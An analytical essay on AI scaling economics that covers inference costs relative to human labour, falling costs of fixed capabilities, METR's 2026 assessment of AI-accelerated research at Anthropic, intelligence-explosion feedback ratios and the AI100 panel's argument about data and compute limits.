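### Whether a bigger bill means a less efficient model

A rising cost per task can simply mean that models are doing larger tasks. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that the relevant figure is the cost of the model's work as a share of what a person would charge.

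Suppose a person charges $100 an hour and a model completes a one-hour task for $5. If its successor completes an eight-hour task for $40, the cost has risen eightfold but is still 5% of what the person would charge. If the successor instead costs $40 on the same one-hour task, its cost has risen to 40% of the person's price, and another eightfold increase would make it more expensive than the person. Only the second case is inference scaling as Redwood Research defines it.

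This distinction affects how to interpret METR's time horizons. A reader of the post suggested comparing how quickly horizons and inference costs double. If both double every 3.6 months, the cost relative to human labour stays constant. Redwood Research suspected that most progress in 2025 was of this sustainable kind, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The post explains what to measure, but it uses invented data, so it doesn't establish how much of the progress was sustainable.

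METR (2026) later proposed measuring it with the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people become more cost-effective than an AI agent. METR tried this measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR estimated that each further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, or very roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

Six AI models then tried to improve a highly optimised entry from March 2026, with up to $10,000 to spend on each run. According to The Decoder, their estimated expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. At the human rate, even $3,300 corresponds to an improvement of only about 1.3%, so people were the better investment on this task for anything beyond a small gain. The result is preliminary, and the test was unusually hard because people had already found the easy improvements, but it shows that giving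 an agent more money does not ensure progress at a competitive price.

### How quickly the cost of a fixed ability falls

The expense of longer reasoning may not last. A company can collect a strong model's successful reasoning and train a smaller model to imitate it, which is called distillation. The company pays for the long reasoning once, when it creates the training data, and then serves users the cheaper model. Developers can also train models to reason more concisely, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.

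In an example from Epoch AI, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million on its low reasoning setting. But each GPT-5.2 token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months. Epoch AI roughly estimated that, overall, the cost of a given level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

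Later in 2026, Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI made a fuller estimate that includes the number of tokens a model uses. For each score on five benchmarks, they found the cheapest model that could reach it at each date. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports that the cost of reaching a given score fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Epoch AI's earlier estimates of declines of 9-fold to 900-fold a year were based on the price per token, which can miss the extra cost of long reasoning.

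The price falls fastest soon after a model first reaches a score, by an average of 66% a quarter (about 75-fold a year). After two years, the decline slows to 32% a quarter (about 5-fold a year). One possible explanation, which the researchers did not test, is that the first company to reach a new level can charge a premium until competitors arrive.

Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* reports an extreme drop in price. OpenAI's o3 reached a certain score on GPQA Diamond for $0.30 a question, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna matched it for $0.0004, about 725 times less. Willison (2026) reported that OpenAI had cut Luna's price by 80% on 30 July. If the estimate uses the reduced price, that one cut accounts for a factor of five. The cut may reflect lower running costs, since OpenAI said it had used GPT-5.6 Sol to make its models cheaper to run.

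If costs fall 13-fold a year, a model that costs 30 times as much to use as its predecessor would fall to the predecessor's original cost in about 16 months. At the lower rate of 5-fold a year, it would take about 25 months. This is strong evidence that the extra cost of longer reasoning isn't permanent. But the cheaper models may have learned to do well on these particular tests, and Epoch AI warns that distilled models tend to be more brittle.

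Falling prices also help most with abilities that are no longer new. Someone who always wants the best model pays the initial price of each advance. In 2026, Epoch AI expected a shortage of computing capacity to make the best models more expensive, while everyday users moved to smaller ones. So Ord's concern remains relevant to the leading models, even if their abilities soon become cheap.

### What longer runs bring in 2026

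*Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much models gain from working longer on a task. It used 71 tasks from two benchmarks, including code optimisation, formal mathematics and scientific work. It compared ten models, four or five in each category, and recorded the best result so far at fixed points in each run. The models had already finished training, so the study measures returns to inference, not to reinforcement learning.

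In their formula, multiplying the running time by a fixed factor multiplies the odds corresponding to a score by a fixed factor:

p / (1 − p) = K × t^κ

where p is the average score as a fraction, t is the running time, and K and κ depend on the model and the kind of task. A larger κ means better returns to a longer run. The researchers fitted the formula to the early part of the runs and predicted the later scores with an average error of 2.31 points. Simply assuming that scores would stop rising gave an error of 3.10, so the formula helped, but over these periods there was not much growth to predict.

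The average score rose from 38.3 to 44.9 as running time increased 2.5 times on one benchmark and 3 times on the other. Treated as a success rate, that is an increase of about 31% in the odds of success. On OpenAI's o1 chart, three times as much reasoning would have nearly doubled the odds. The comparison is rough because these scores measure the quality of a solution as well as success, but it suggests that longer reasoning can help much less on long, open-ended tasks than in competition mathematics.

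Improvements also became less common later in the run, which the average does not show. On a typical task, 83% of models improved their result in the first interval, but only 48% did in the last. On one group of tasks, three of the models had made at least 91% of their measured gains by the time they had used 60% of the budget. Zheng and colleagues tested a rule that stops a run when further gains no longer seem worthwhile. It saved about a third of the running time and lowered scores by 2.4% and 3.3% on the two benchmarks.

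Training compute and inference compute can partly replace each other. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times the inference compute to reach the same score. MIRI also found that the gains from more inference compute level off, and that models with more training score higher at any given amount of inference compute.

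By this estimate, cutting training compute tenfold saves compute overall only if the original model's total use would take less than about 4% of its training compute. Increasing training compute tenfold saves compute overall if the original model's total use would take more than about nine times its training compute. A company with many users therefore has a reason to shift compute from inference back to training.

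### One model at two points on a chart

Whether a new model appears to be an advance can depend on its reasoning setting. On ARC-AGI-3, in ARC Prize's Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. The low-effort score is well below the previous record of 30.16%, while the maximum-effort score is more than double that record. The two scores differ by 2.1 in log-odds, which is about two months of progress at the pace of the previous spring and summer.

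In this case, the test cost about a third less at maximum effort than at low effort, probably because a model that reasons more about each move needs fewer moves. A fair progress chart should therefore show each run's actual cost as well as its effort setting.

Tests with too small a budget can also underestimate a model's ability. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* describes tests on RE-Bench, a set of open-ended problems in machine-learning research. The researchers had expected the problems to be far too hard for models such as o1-preview, but the models' results kept improving when they had more time.

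Artificial Analysis' *How GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna compare on intelligence vs cost* (2026) makes a better comparison by plotting each model's score against its cost per task at several reasoning settings. The GPT-5.6 models scored higher than GPT-5.5 for the same cost, so the improvement did not come simply from customers paying for longer reasoning. A lower profit margin could explain some of it, because the chart uses prices rather than OpenAI's own costs.

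### Whether reasoning was a one-time gain

The record on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from o1-mini's 136.6 in September 2024 to 174 by November 2026. At 6 points a year, the pace Epoch AI gives for non-reasoning models, it would have reached only about 150. If the move to reasoning models had brought a single gain, the record should have jumped and then returned to that earlier pace.

A one-time gain can explain the initial jump but not two years of faster progress. Companies may have needed a year to exploit the new methods, which would make that gain larger. But even if the gain continued until GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025, the old pace would then have added only about 8 points by November 2026, leaving the record 16 points below its actual level.

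Repeated improvements in reinforcement learning and reasoning are the most likely main cause of OpenAI's progress from late 2024 to the end of 2025, when its pretraining loss was almost flat. Longer reasoning alone probably could not have sustained the pace. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the capacity of AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. At that rate, a thirtyfold increase takes more than two years, so companies could not have made every answer 30 times longer each year without serving far fewer requests or running their models more efficiently.

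Some forecasts put the slowdown later. *METR Time Horizons*, for example, raised the possibility that the fast growth in time horizons would fade during 2026 and 2027. METR's November results show no slowdown yet, but they do not show that reinforcement learning is still as productive as before. OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall quickly in early 2026, a few months after Ord argued that reinforcement learning was approaching its limits. If the returns from reinforcement learning weakened while pretraining improved, the overall measures could have kept rising at the same pace.

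## Better methods and AI-assisted research as causes of the faster pace

Better methods can lower a model's loss or raise its scores without more training compute, and in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were using their own models to help find them. In November, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the change. The public cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

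### How researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency

To measure how much more efficient a new method is than an old one, researchers have to estimate how much compute the old method would have needed for the same result. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10^25. It then extends the scaling curve for its 2025 methods and finds that they would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model. The 2026 methods needed 30% of that, so they are about 3.3 times as efficient.

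This calculation relies on extrapolating a scaling law, because the company never trained a model on 10^26 FLOP with its old methods. The estimated gain is only as reliable as that extrapolation. Davidson guesses that rumours of tenfold yearly gains inside AI companies come from calculations like this one.

Outsiders don't have the companies' scaling curves, so they infer efficiency gains by comparing published models, and their estimates differ widely. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given loss had been halving about every eight months, a gain of about 3 times a year. A later Epoch AI estimate, based on benchmark scores, was about 6 times a year. Aaron Scher, a researcher at MIRI, estimated 16 to 60 times a year.

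The estimates differ largely because they measure different things. Benchmark scores reflect improvements in post-training, which pretraining loss misses. Scher studied catch-up progress, or how quickly later models reach a level that another model reached first. A later model can be trained on text from a stronger model, and the calculation leaves out the stronger model's compute. A company training the world's strongest model has no stronger model to learn from. The highest estimates are therefore better measures of how quickly the compute needed to reproduce an existing ability falls than of how quickly methods improve at the frontier.

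The decline in OpenAI's losses in 2026 could be due mostly to more compute or mostly to better methods, depending on how fast the methods became more efficient. With an assumed loss floor of 0.5, the decline corresponds to effective compute growing about 22-fold a year. If OpenAI's methods became 3 times as efficient each year, its training compute had to grow about 7-fold to make up the rest. If they became 6 times as efficient, compute had to grow a little under 4-fold, and if they became 16 times as efficient, only about 1.4-fold.

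### Methods that work better at larger scale

Some methods help a little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. Davidson's example is mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of a model's parameters for each token, whereas a dense model uses all of them. In his hypothetical numbers, mixture of experts is 1.1 times as efficient as a dense model at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. The table shows how much compute a dense model would need to match each result.

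| Training compute | Dense model | Mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 FLOP | 10^20 | 1.1 × 10^20 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 |

A company that goes from a small dense model to a large mixture of experts multiplies its effective compute by 400,000. If it changes the design first and then scales up, the design accounts for a factor of 1.1 and compute for a factor of about 364,000. If it scales up first, compute accounts for a factor of 100,000 and the design for a factor of 4. Both calculations are correct. They differ because most of the design's benefit appears only when the company also has the compute, and no measurement can assign a benefit that depends on both to just one of them.

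The same problem affects gw's explanation of OpenAI's loss record, which is that the company benefited from two years of accumulated research when it resumed larger training runs. If some of that research helped only in large training runs, there is no single answer to whether research or compute produced the gain.

Davidson proposes that a company test its 2026 methods with its 2025 compute budget. This would answer the narrower question of how much the new methods would have helped if compute had stayed the same. In his example, the resulting model uses 10^25 FLOP and the old methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 to match it, so the gain is 2.5 times instead of 3.3. He expects the difference to be small in practice because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and compute does not grow much in that time.

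### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Before METR finished its work, Anthropic published its own measure in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development. It said Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. The company had not found a sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI.

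Those two statements are compatible. If the 26% took no human time and people did everything else at their old speed, the work would take 74% as long, a speed-up of only 1.35 times. To double the pace, AI would also have to speed up the work that people still lead.

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR did the assessment. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used for data analysis.

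The main measure was Anthropic's capability index, the AECI. METR compared its growth since October 2025 with its earlier growth.

| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9× (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, across other analysis choices | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgment for well-specified tasks | about 2×, and 1.3× or 3× would not be surprising |

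The 95% interval understates the uncertainty about the acceleration because it covers only one method of analysis, and some other reasonable choices give almost no acceleration. METR suggests that the lower figure of 1.4 may arise because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Either way, public data offer less support for a doubling across the industry, since adding the newest models to Epoch AI's index raised its fitted slope by only about a tenth.

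Much of the evidence comes from models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three that finished training in July, August to September, and September to October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic had reported a 1.7-fold acceleration in its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR explained that its own figure was higher because it included newer unreleased models.

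These extra models change the interpretation as well as the number. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that someone who looks only at released models can argue that Mythos Preview was a one-time jump and that progress then continued at its old rate. Anthropic drew roughly that conclusion in September. The unreleased models make that conclusion much harder to defend, but outsiders cannot test those models.

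Adding unreleased models could also exaggerate the pace if they were dated by a different event from the other models. Suppose an analyst dates released models by their launch and unreleased ones by the end of training, and that launch normally comes two months after training ends. A gain from a released model to an unreleased one that seems to have taken 12 months would actually have taken 14. Correcting for this would reduce a measured acceleration of 1.9 times to about 1.6.

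METR had not expected a doubling. It thought a large acceleration would be surprising, because research has diminishing returns and progress depends on growth in compute. Most of the METR staff who worked on the project changed their minds after seeing the internal data, though they still disagree with one another. Other informed observers had also expected less. In May, Todd (2026) wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI was helping researchers but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration, and thezvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The METR staff's change of mind is some reason to trust their conclusion, because they saw evidence that outsiders cannot examine.

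The change may be smaller than it appears. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. Consistent with this, three Sonnet models released during that time had nearly the same pretraining loss, although their benchmark scores kept rising. The AECI is also skewed towards tasks with checkable answers. However, METR notes that some growth rates had increased further in recent months and that the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

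### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI, but says this figure is substantially uncertain. It thinks other causes played a large part when the pace first rose in late 2025.

METR claims that training compute at Anthropic did not start growing faster, so something else must explain the change of pace. Better methods are the obvious candidate, but better data or more experiments could also have contributed. Compute could have kept growing at its usual rate and contributed as much progress each year as before. The acceleration therefore gives no direct evidence for or against a scaling law.

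The published evidence on how much AI has contributed to the faster pace is much weaker than the evidence about compute. In informal polls on Anthropic's Slack, staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, double the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae, METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and because speeding up employees does not necessarily speed up the company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey, citing its sample size, the framing of its questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers.

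A twelvefold gain for individuals could be consistent with the company only doubling its pace. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, all the work together would take about half as long. The remaining 45% might include waiting for experiments to run or deciding which results to trust.

Anthropic's code output is a less subjective measure. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) argues from standard economic models that coding agents alone must therefore have more than doubled the effective output of an Anthropic researcher. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

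A simple model shows what the answer depends on. Suppose that research output is proportional to

(code)^s × (other work)^(1 − s)

where s is the importance of coding. If code increases 8-fold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^s. That is a doubling if s is one third, but only 1.7 times if s is one quarter. Kwa also assumes that each line is as useful and as concise as code written before 2025. If agents use twice as many lines for the same job, the real increase is 4-fold, and with s at one third output rises by 1.6 times.

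OpenAI attributes most of the faster fall in its pretraining loss to research and compute, and only part to automation. The timing supports this. The faster fall began around February 2026, and in March OpenAI's agents still completed only 13% of its four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help. AI may already have been assisting people, but agents working alone are unlikely to have started the faster fall. OpenAI's account does not contradict METR's estimate for Anthropic, which covers a different company and uses benchmark scores instead of loss.

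If AI is making research much faster, discoveries outside the AI companies might be arriving faster too. In an August 2026 study in METR's *Notes*, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for such a change in public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. These records do not depend on what AI companies choose to disclose, but they reflect both the models' ability and the money spent on them. For example, the rise in reported software flaws in May 2026 may partly reflect the usage credits that Anthropic had committed to finding them.

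### Why Anthropic's August report was more cautious

In its August Risk Report, a public assessment of its models' dangers, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had lowered its confidence in that judgment because its most concrete tests were saturating and no longer captured improvements in its models.

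Anthropic was less certain in the private version of its report, which METR read. Its central estimate was just below two, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

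Anthropic and METR were also answering different questions. Anthropic compared the speed of its research with what it would have been without AI, while METR compared the current pace of improvement with the pace before October 2025, whatever the cause. If the pace doubled from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2, so AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.67. METR's doubling and Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" can therefore both be true.

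This reconciliation works for only some of the values that METR considers possible. If the pace had tripled and AI had caused the same share of the increase, AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 2.1. The calculation ignores any help that AI was already giving before October 2025, and counting that help would raise the factor further. Models that finished training after the August report add to the gap, since METR's estimate applies to October.

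METR said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Different definitions do not fully explain this understatement. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

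Sam McCandlish of Anthropic accepted many of METR's conclusions. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say by how much. He defended the redactions by saying that revealing the causes of the speed-up would harm Anthropic commercially and help others go faster. That reason is plausible, but the redactions leave outsiders unable to tell which methods improved or how METR arrived at its figure of 80%.

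### Whether faster research could sustain itself

A company whose AI doubles the pace of research has not necessarily started a process that keeps accelerating. Each new model may speed up the search for the next improvement, but improvements also tend to get harder to find. Davidson describes the balance between the two with a ratio:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of inputs to AI research

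If r is 1.2, doubling the inputs produces 1.2 doublings of efficiency. Suppose AI does all the research using a fixed stock of chips, and each doubling of efficiency doubles the amount of research it can do. Each new doubling of efficiency then needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last.

| r | Research needed for the next doubling | Research done per month | Time for the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
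| 1.2 | 1.78× | 2× | 11% shorter |
| 1.0 | 2× | 2× | unchanged |
| 0.8 | 2.38× | 2× | 19% longer |

Above 1, each doubling arrives sooner than the one before. Davidson and others call this runaway process a software intelligence explosion. Below 1, progress continues but slows. As long as people still do part of the research, the feedback is weaker than in the table, because better models do not increase the number of human researchers.

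Methods that work better at larger scale make r hard to estimate. Companies have been increasing their compute, so the measured gains from these methods are larger than they would be in this scenario, where the number of chips stays fixed. Davidson considers the resulting error small, but it can matter when r is close to 1. In an example with figures he invented, research inputs triple in a year. The uncorrected efficiency gain of 3.3 times gives an r of 1.10, while the corrected gain of 2.5 times gives 0.83.

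Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed a fuller economic model of this feedback in a July 2026 note for METR. Cunningham and his co-authors estimated that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself. They made this estimate before METR had assessed Anthropic's newest models, but a doubled pace does not contradict it, because a single large improvement in AI assistance would also raise the pace for a while. One year of faster progress is too little to distinguish such a temporary increase from self-sustaining growth.

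Naam doubts that an intelligence explosion has begun. His strongest evidence is that OpenAI's agents have improved slowly at completing real research tasks reliably. If people still have to check and repair much of the work, better models contribute less to research than their benchmark scores suggest. METR's findings at Anthropic partly support this view, since staff there said that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people.

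METR also saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. It found no evidence of limits on methods, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, and concluded there was a significant risk of even faster acceleration. It was not confident, because its view of the possible limits had changed several times as Anthropic gave it more detailed information. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of those limits, as thezvi notes, so outsiders cannot judge how close any of them might be.

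## The argument that scaling is running out

Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. Its third report, published on 10 November 2026, argued that limits on data and compute had already begun to constrain progress. Five days earlier, METR had seen no limit on either that would stop Anthropic's progress within a year. The panel's worries about data and cost are reasonable, but they concern the supply of inputs to a scaling law, not whether the law still holds.

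### The panel's case

The 12-person panel, chaired by Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, credited scaling with the main advances in generative AI since 2021. *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the panel also found new, high-quality data is running short and compute for frontier models costs too much. The panel expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. One of its takeaways, listed in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026), is that the constraints are "shifting the frontier toward reasoning and inference-time compute".

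The Chinchilla formula strengthens this case, because each tenfold increase in compute needs about 3.2 times as much text and brings a smaller fall in loss than the one before. People don't write fast enough to meet that demand for long. The cost also rises tenfold unless chips get cheaper, so a company has little reason to pay it if a better algorithm or longer reasoning can bring the same improvement. OpenAI made roughly that choice with GPT-5.

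The panel called the pace of the past five years unprecedented and did not predict a halt. It said the next five years should be just as surprising if that pace continues. Wooldridge also planned to discuss why insiders in the field had underestimated how far scaling would go, according to *AI100* (2026), Stanford HAI's announcement of a talk he gave that month.

Constantin quotes the panel as warning, "This report will be out of date by the time you read it." The warning proved right about pretraining within two weeks, when OpenAI published its loss record on 22 November. Better methods may explain much of the steep fall in loss in 2026, as the panel would expect, but the record is hard to reconcile with the idea that progress had moved away from pretraining.

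### How much text is left

Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI made the best-known estimate of the supply in *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2024). They put the usable stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. That figure excludes low-quality text and allows for some repetition. They expected developers to be using all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

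Disclosed training sets are much smaller. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion in 2025. The table shows the largest training run that each estimate of the stock would support, assuming compute is 6 × parameters × tokens.

| Usable text | Compute at 20 tokens per parameter | Compute at 200 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion tokens | 3 × 10^27 FLOP | 3 × 10^26 FLOP |
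| 300 trillion tokens | 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP | 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP |
| 1,000 trillion tokens | 3 × 10^29 FLOP | 3 × 10^28 FLOP |

Epoch AI's Josh You did not expect any company to reach a training run of 10^27 FLOP before 2027. The text in the central estimate would support a run 27 times that size at Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, but less than three times that size at 200 tokens per parameter. Companies often choose a high ratio because smaller models are cheaper to run, but these models, one of the remedies the panel expected, need more text for the same compute.

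Developers can also train on the same text several times. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained about 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters and 900 billion tokens, to measure how much value is lost. Their formula is

D′ = U × (1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−R/15.4)))

where U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of times the model sees them again after the first pass, and D′ is the amount of new text that would be equally useful.

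| Passes through the text | Equivalent amount of new text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0× |
| 4 | 3.7× |
| 10 | 7.8× |
| 40 | 15.2× |
| Unlimited | 16.4× |

Training on the same text four times is almost as good as training once on four times as much new text. Training on it forty times uses forty times the compute of a single pass but is worth only about fifteen times the text. The estimate of 300 trillion tokens already allows for repetition, so multiplying it by these figures would count repetition twice. The figures are more useful for scarce, valuable material such as good code, which a company could repeat while using ordinary web pages once. It is less certain that they hold for much larger models, because large models memorise text more easily.

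Whether synthetic data harms a model depends on how developers use the data. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) trained each new model on the output of the previous one. The models gradually lost the rarer features of the original data and then deteriorated badly. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) kept the original data and added synthetic text to it, which is closer to what AI companies do, and the models did not collapse.

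Synthetic text is most likely to help when something other than the model can check it. A company can ask a model for a thousand programs, run them all and train only on those that work, which are better than the model's typical output. No such filter exists for history essays or business advice, so a data shortage would probably slow progress there first. The rapid fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026 was on code, so it doesn't show that developers have solved the data shortage for other kinds of text.

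### The supply and cost of compute

Bogaart and colleagues report that the amount of AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, it grew roughly 6-fold. Some signs suggest growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. Total capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

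Growth at this rate is hard to describe as running out, but the slowdown since 2023 matters. If a company's largest training run always uses the same share of the total chip supply, a tenfold increase now takes two and a half years, compared with about 15 months at the 2023 rate. At the current rate, loss would fall by only about 0.03 a year from Chinchilla's level under the 2022 formula. One company can grow faster by taking a larger share of the chips, but only for a while.

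Growth in compute supply alone therefore could not sustain the pace of OpenAI's loss record in 2026. If the loss floor is 0.5, that pace implies that effective compute grows 22-fold a year. With training compute growing 2.5-fold, better methods would have to supply the remaining factor of nine, which is above most researchers' estimates of algorithmic efficiency gains. The panel's emphasis on algorithms looks right on this point.

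Electricity is harder to expand than chip production. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) put the power capacity of AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts. If computing capacity kept growing 2.5-fold a year and chips did 40% more work per watt each year, power capacity would have to grow about 1.8-fold a year. It would reach about 170 gigawatts after three years, roughly a third of average US electricity use. Local opposition could make that difficult. Constantin reports that US voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in the week before the panel's report.

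If chips also do 40% more work per dollar each year, spending would have to rise to nearly six times its present level in three years. The panel found no effect of AI in macroeconomic data or companies' returns, and it doubts that the returns justify even current investment. "AI is not yet paying its way," it wrote. This is a serious argument about whether investors will keep paying, but it doesn't address whether the scaling law holds.

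Longer reasoning is also limited by the chip shortage, since the chips that run a model could often be used to train its successor. But it benefits more than training does from new hardware, because chips have improved at running agents by more than their raw speed suggests. The price of longer answers is therefore falling faster than the price of a bigger training run.

### Small models that beat large ones

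Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher and a member of the AI100 panel, argues that adding parameters has become a poor way to improve a model. In *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, she points to small recent models that beat much larger older ones. In one of her examples, Meta's Llama 3 8B, released in April 2024, outperformed Falcon 180B, which Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute had released seven months earlier.

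| | Llama 3 8B | Falcon 180B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 8 billion | 180 billion |
| Training tokens | 15 trillion | 3.5 trillion |
| Training compute | 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP | 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Loss predicted by the 2022 formula | 1.949 | 1.877 |

Llama has 22 times fewer parameters, but Meta trained it on more than four times as much text, so it used only about five times less compute. This makes the comparison much weaker evidence against scaling than the parameter counts alone suggest.

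The formula predicts a lower loss for Falcon than for Llama if both models learn from text of the same quality. A model with Chinchilla's balance of size and data could match Llama's predicted loss with about a ninth of Falcon's compute. Meta's better data, methods and post-training therefore had to improve Llama as much as a roughly ninefold increase in compute would for it to match Falcon. Hooker is right that such improvements can outweigh a large advantage in compute, although this is one pair of models and Falcon may have been unusually inefficient.

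The same improvements also help larger models. Meta trained a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 alongside the small one, using the same methods and the same amount of text. It reported that the larger model scored 82% on MMLU, compared with 68% for the small one. When a small model beats an older large one, that is evidence that methods have improved, but not that size has stopped helping.

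### What a fixed amount of compute can achieve

A fairer test of Hooker's argument is whether newer models do better than older ones at the same compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to about 7,000 checkpoints, or saved versions of models, from 2022 to 2026. Most were open models that anyone can download, and the researchers tested more than 2,000 themselves.

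They wanted to know what good post-training can achieve with a given amount of pretraining compute, so they looked near the top of the range of scores. For each benchmark, they estimated the score that 98% of models at a given level of compute fail to exceed. The curve they fitted to this limit is

q(z) = y₀ + L × σ(a + βz)

where z is the base-10 logarithm of pretraining compute, y₀ is the lowest value of the limit and y₀ + L is its ceiling. σ is the usual S-shaped function, and a and β set where the limit rises and how steeply. Zhang and colleagues fitted the curve to models from one period and checked it against models from the next.

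| Benchmark | What it tests | Limit at 10^24 FLOP | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Difficult exam questions | 56% | Stable |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% | Stable |
| BBH | Varied reasoning problems | 70% | Stable |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 54% | Stable |
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 83% | Some change, early on |
| MATH Level 5 | Competition mathematics | 54% | Kept rising |

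On the four stable benchmarks, newer models did not consistently beat the limit for their compute, which counts against the idea that clever methods are rapidly making compute irrelevant. They did beat it in mathematics, and better reinforcement learning is a likely explanation. Zhang and colleagues also checked whether answers had leaked into the training data, but found no clear evidence that this had inflated scores on the 2025 AIME competition.

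"Stable" here means that the share of newer models below the limit stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. A share of 96% would still count as stable, even though twice as many models as intended would exceed the limit.

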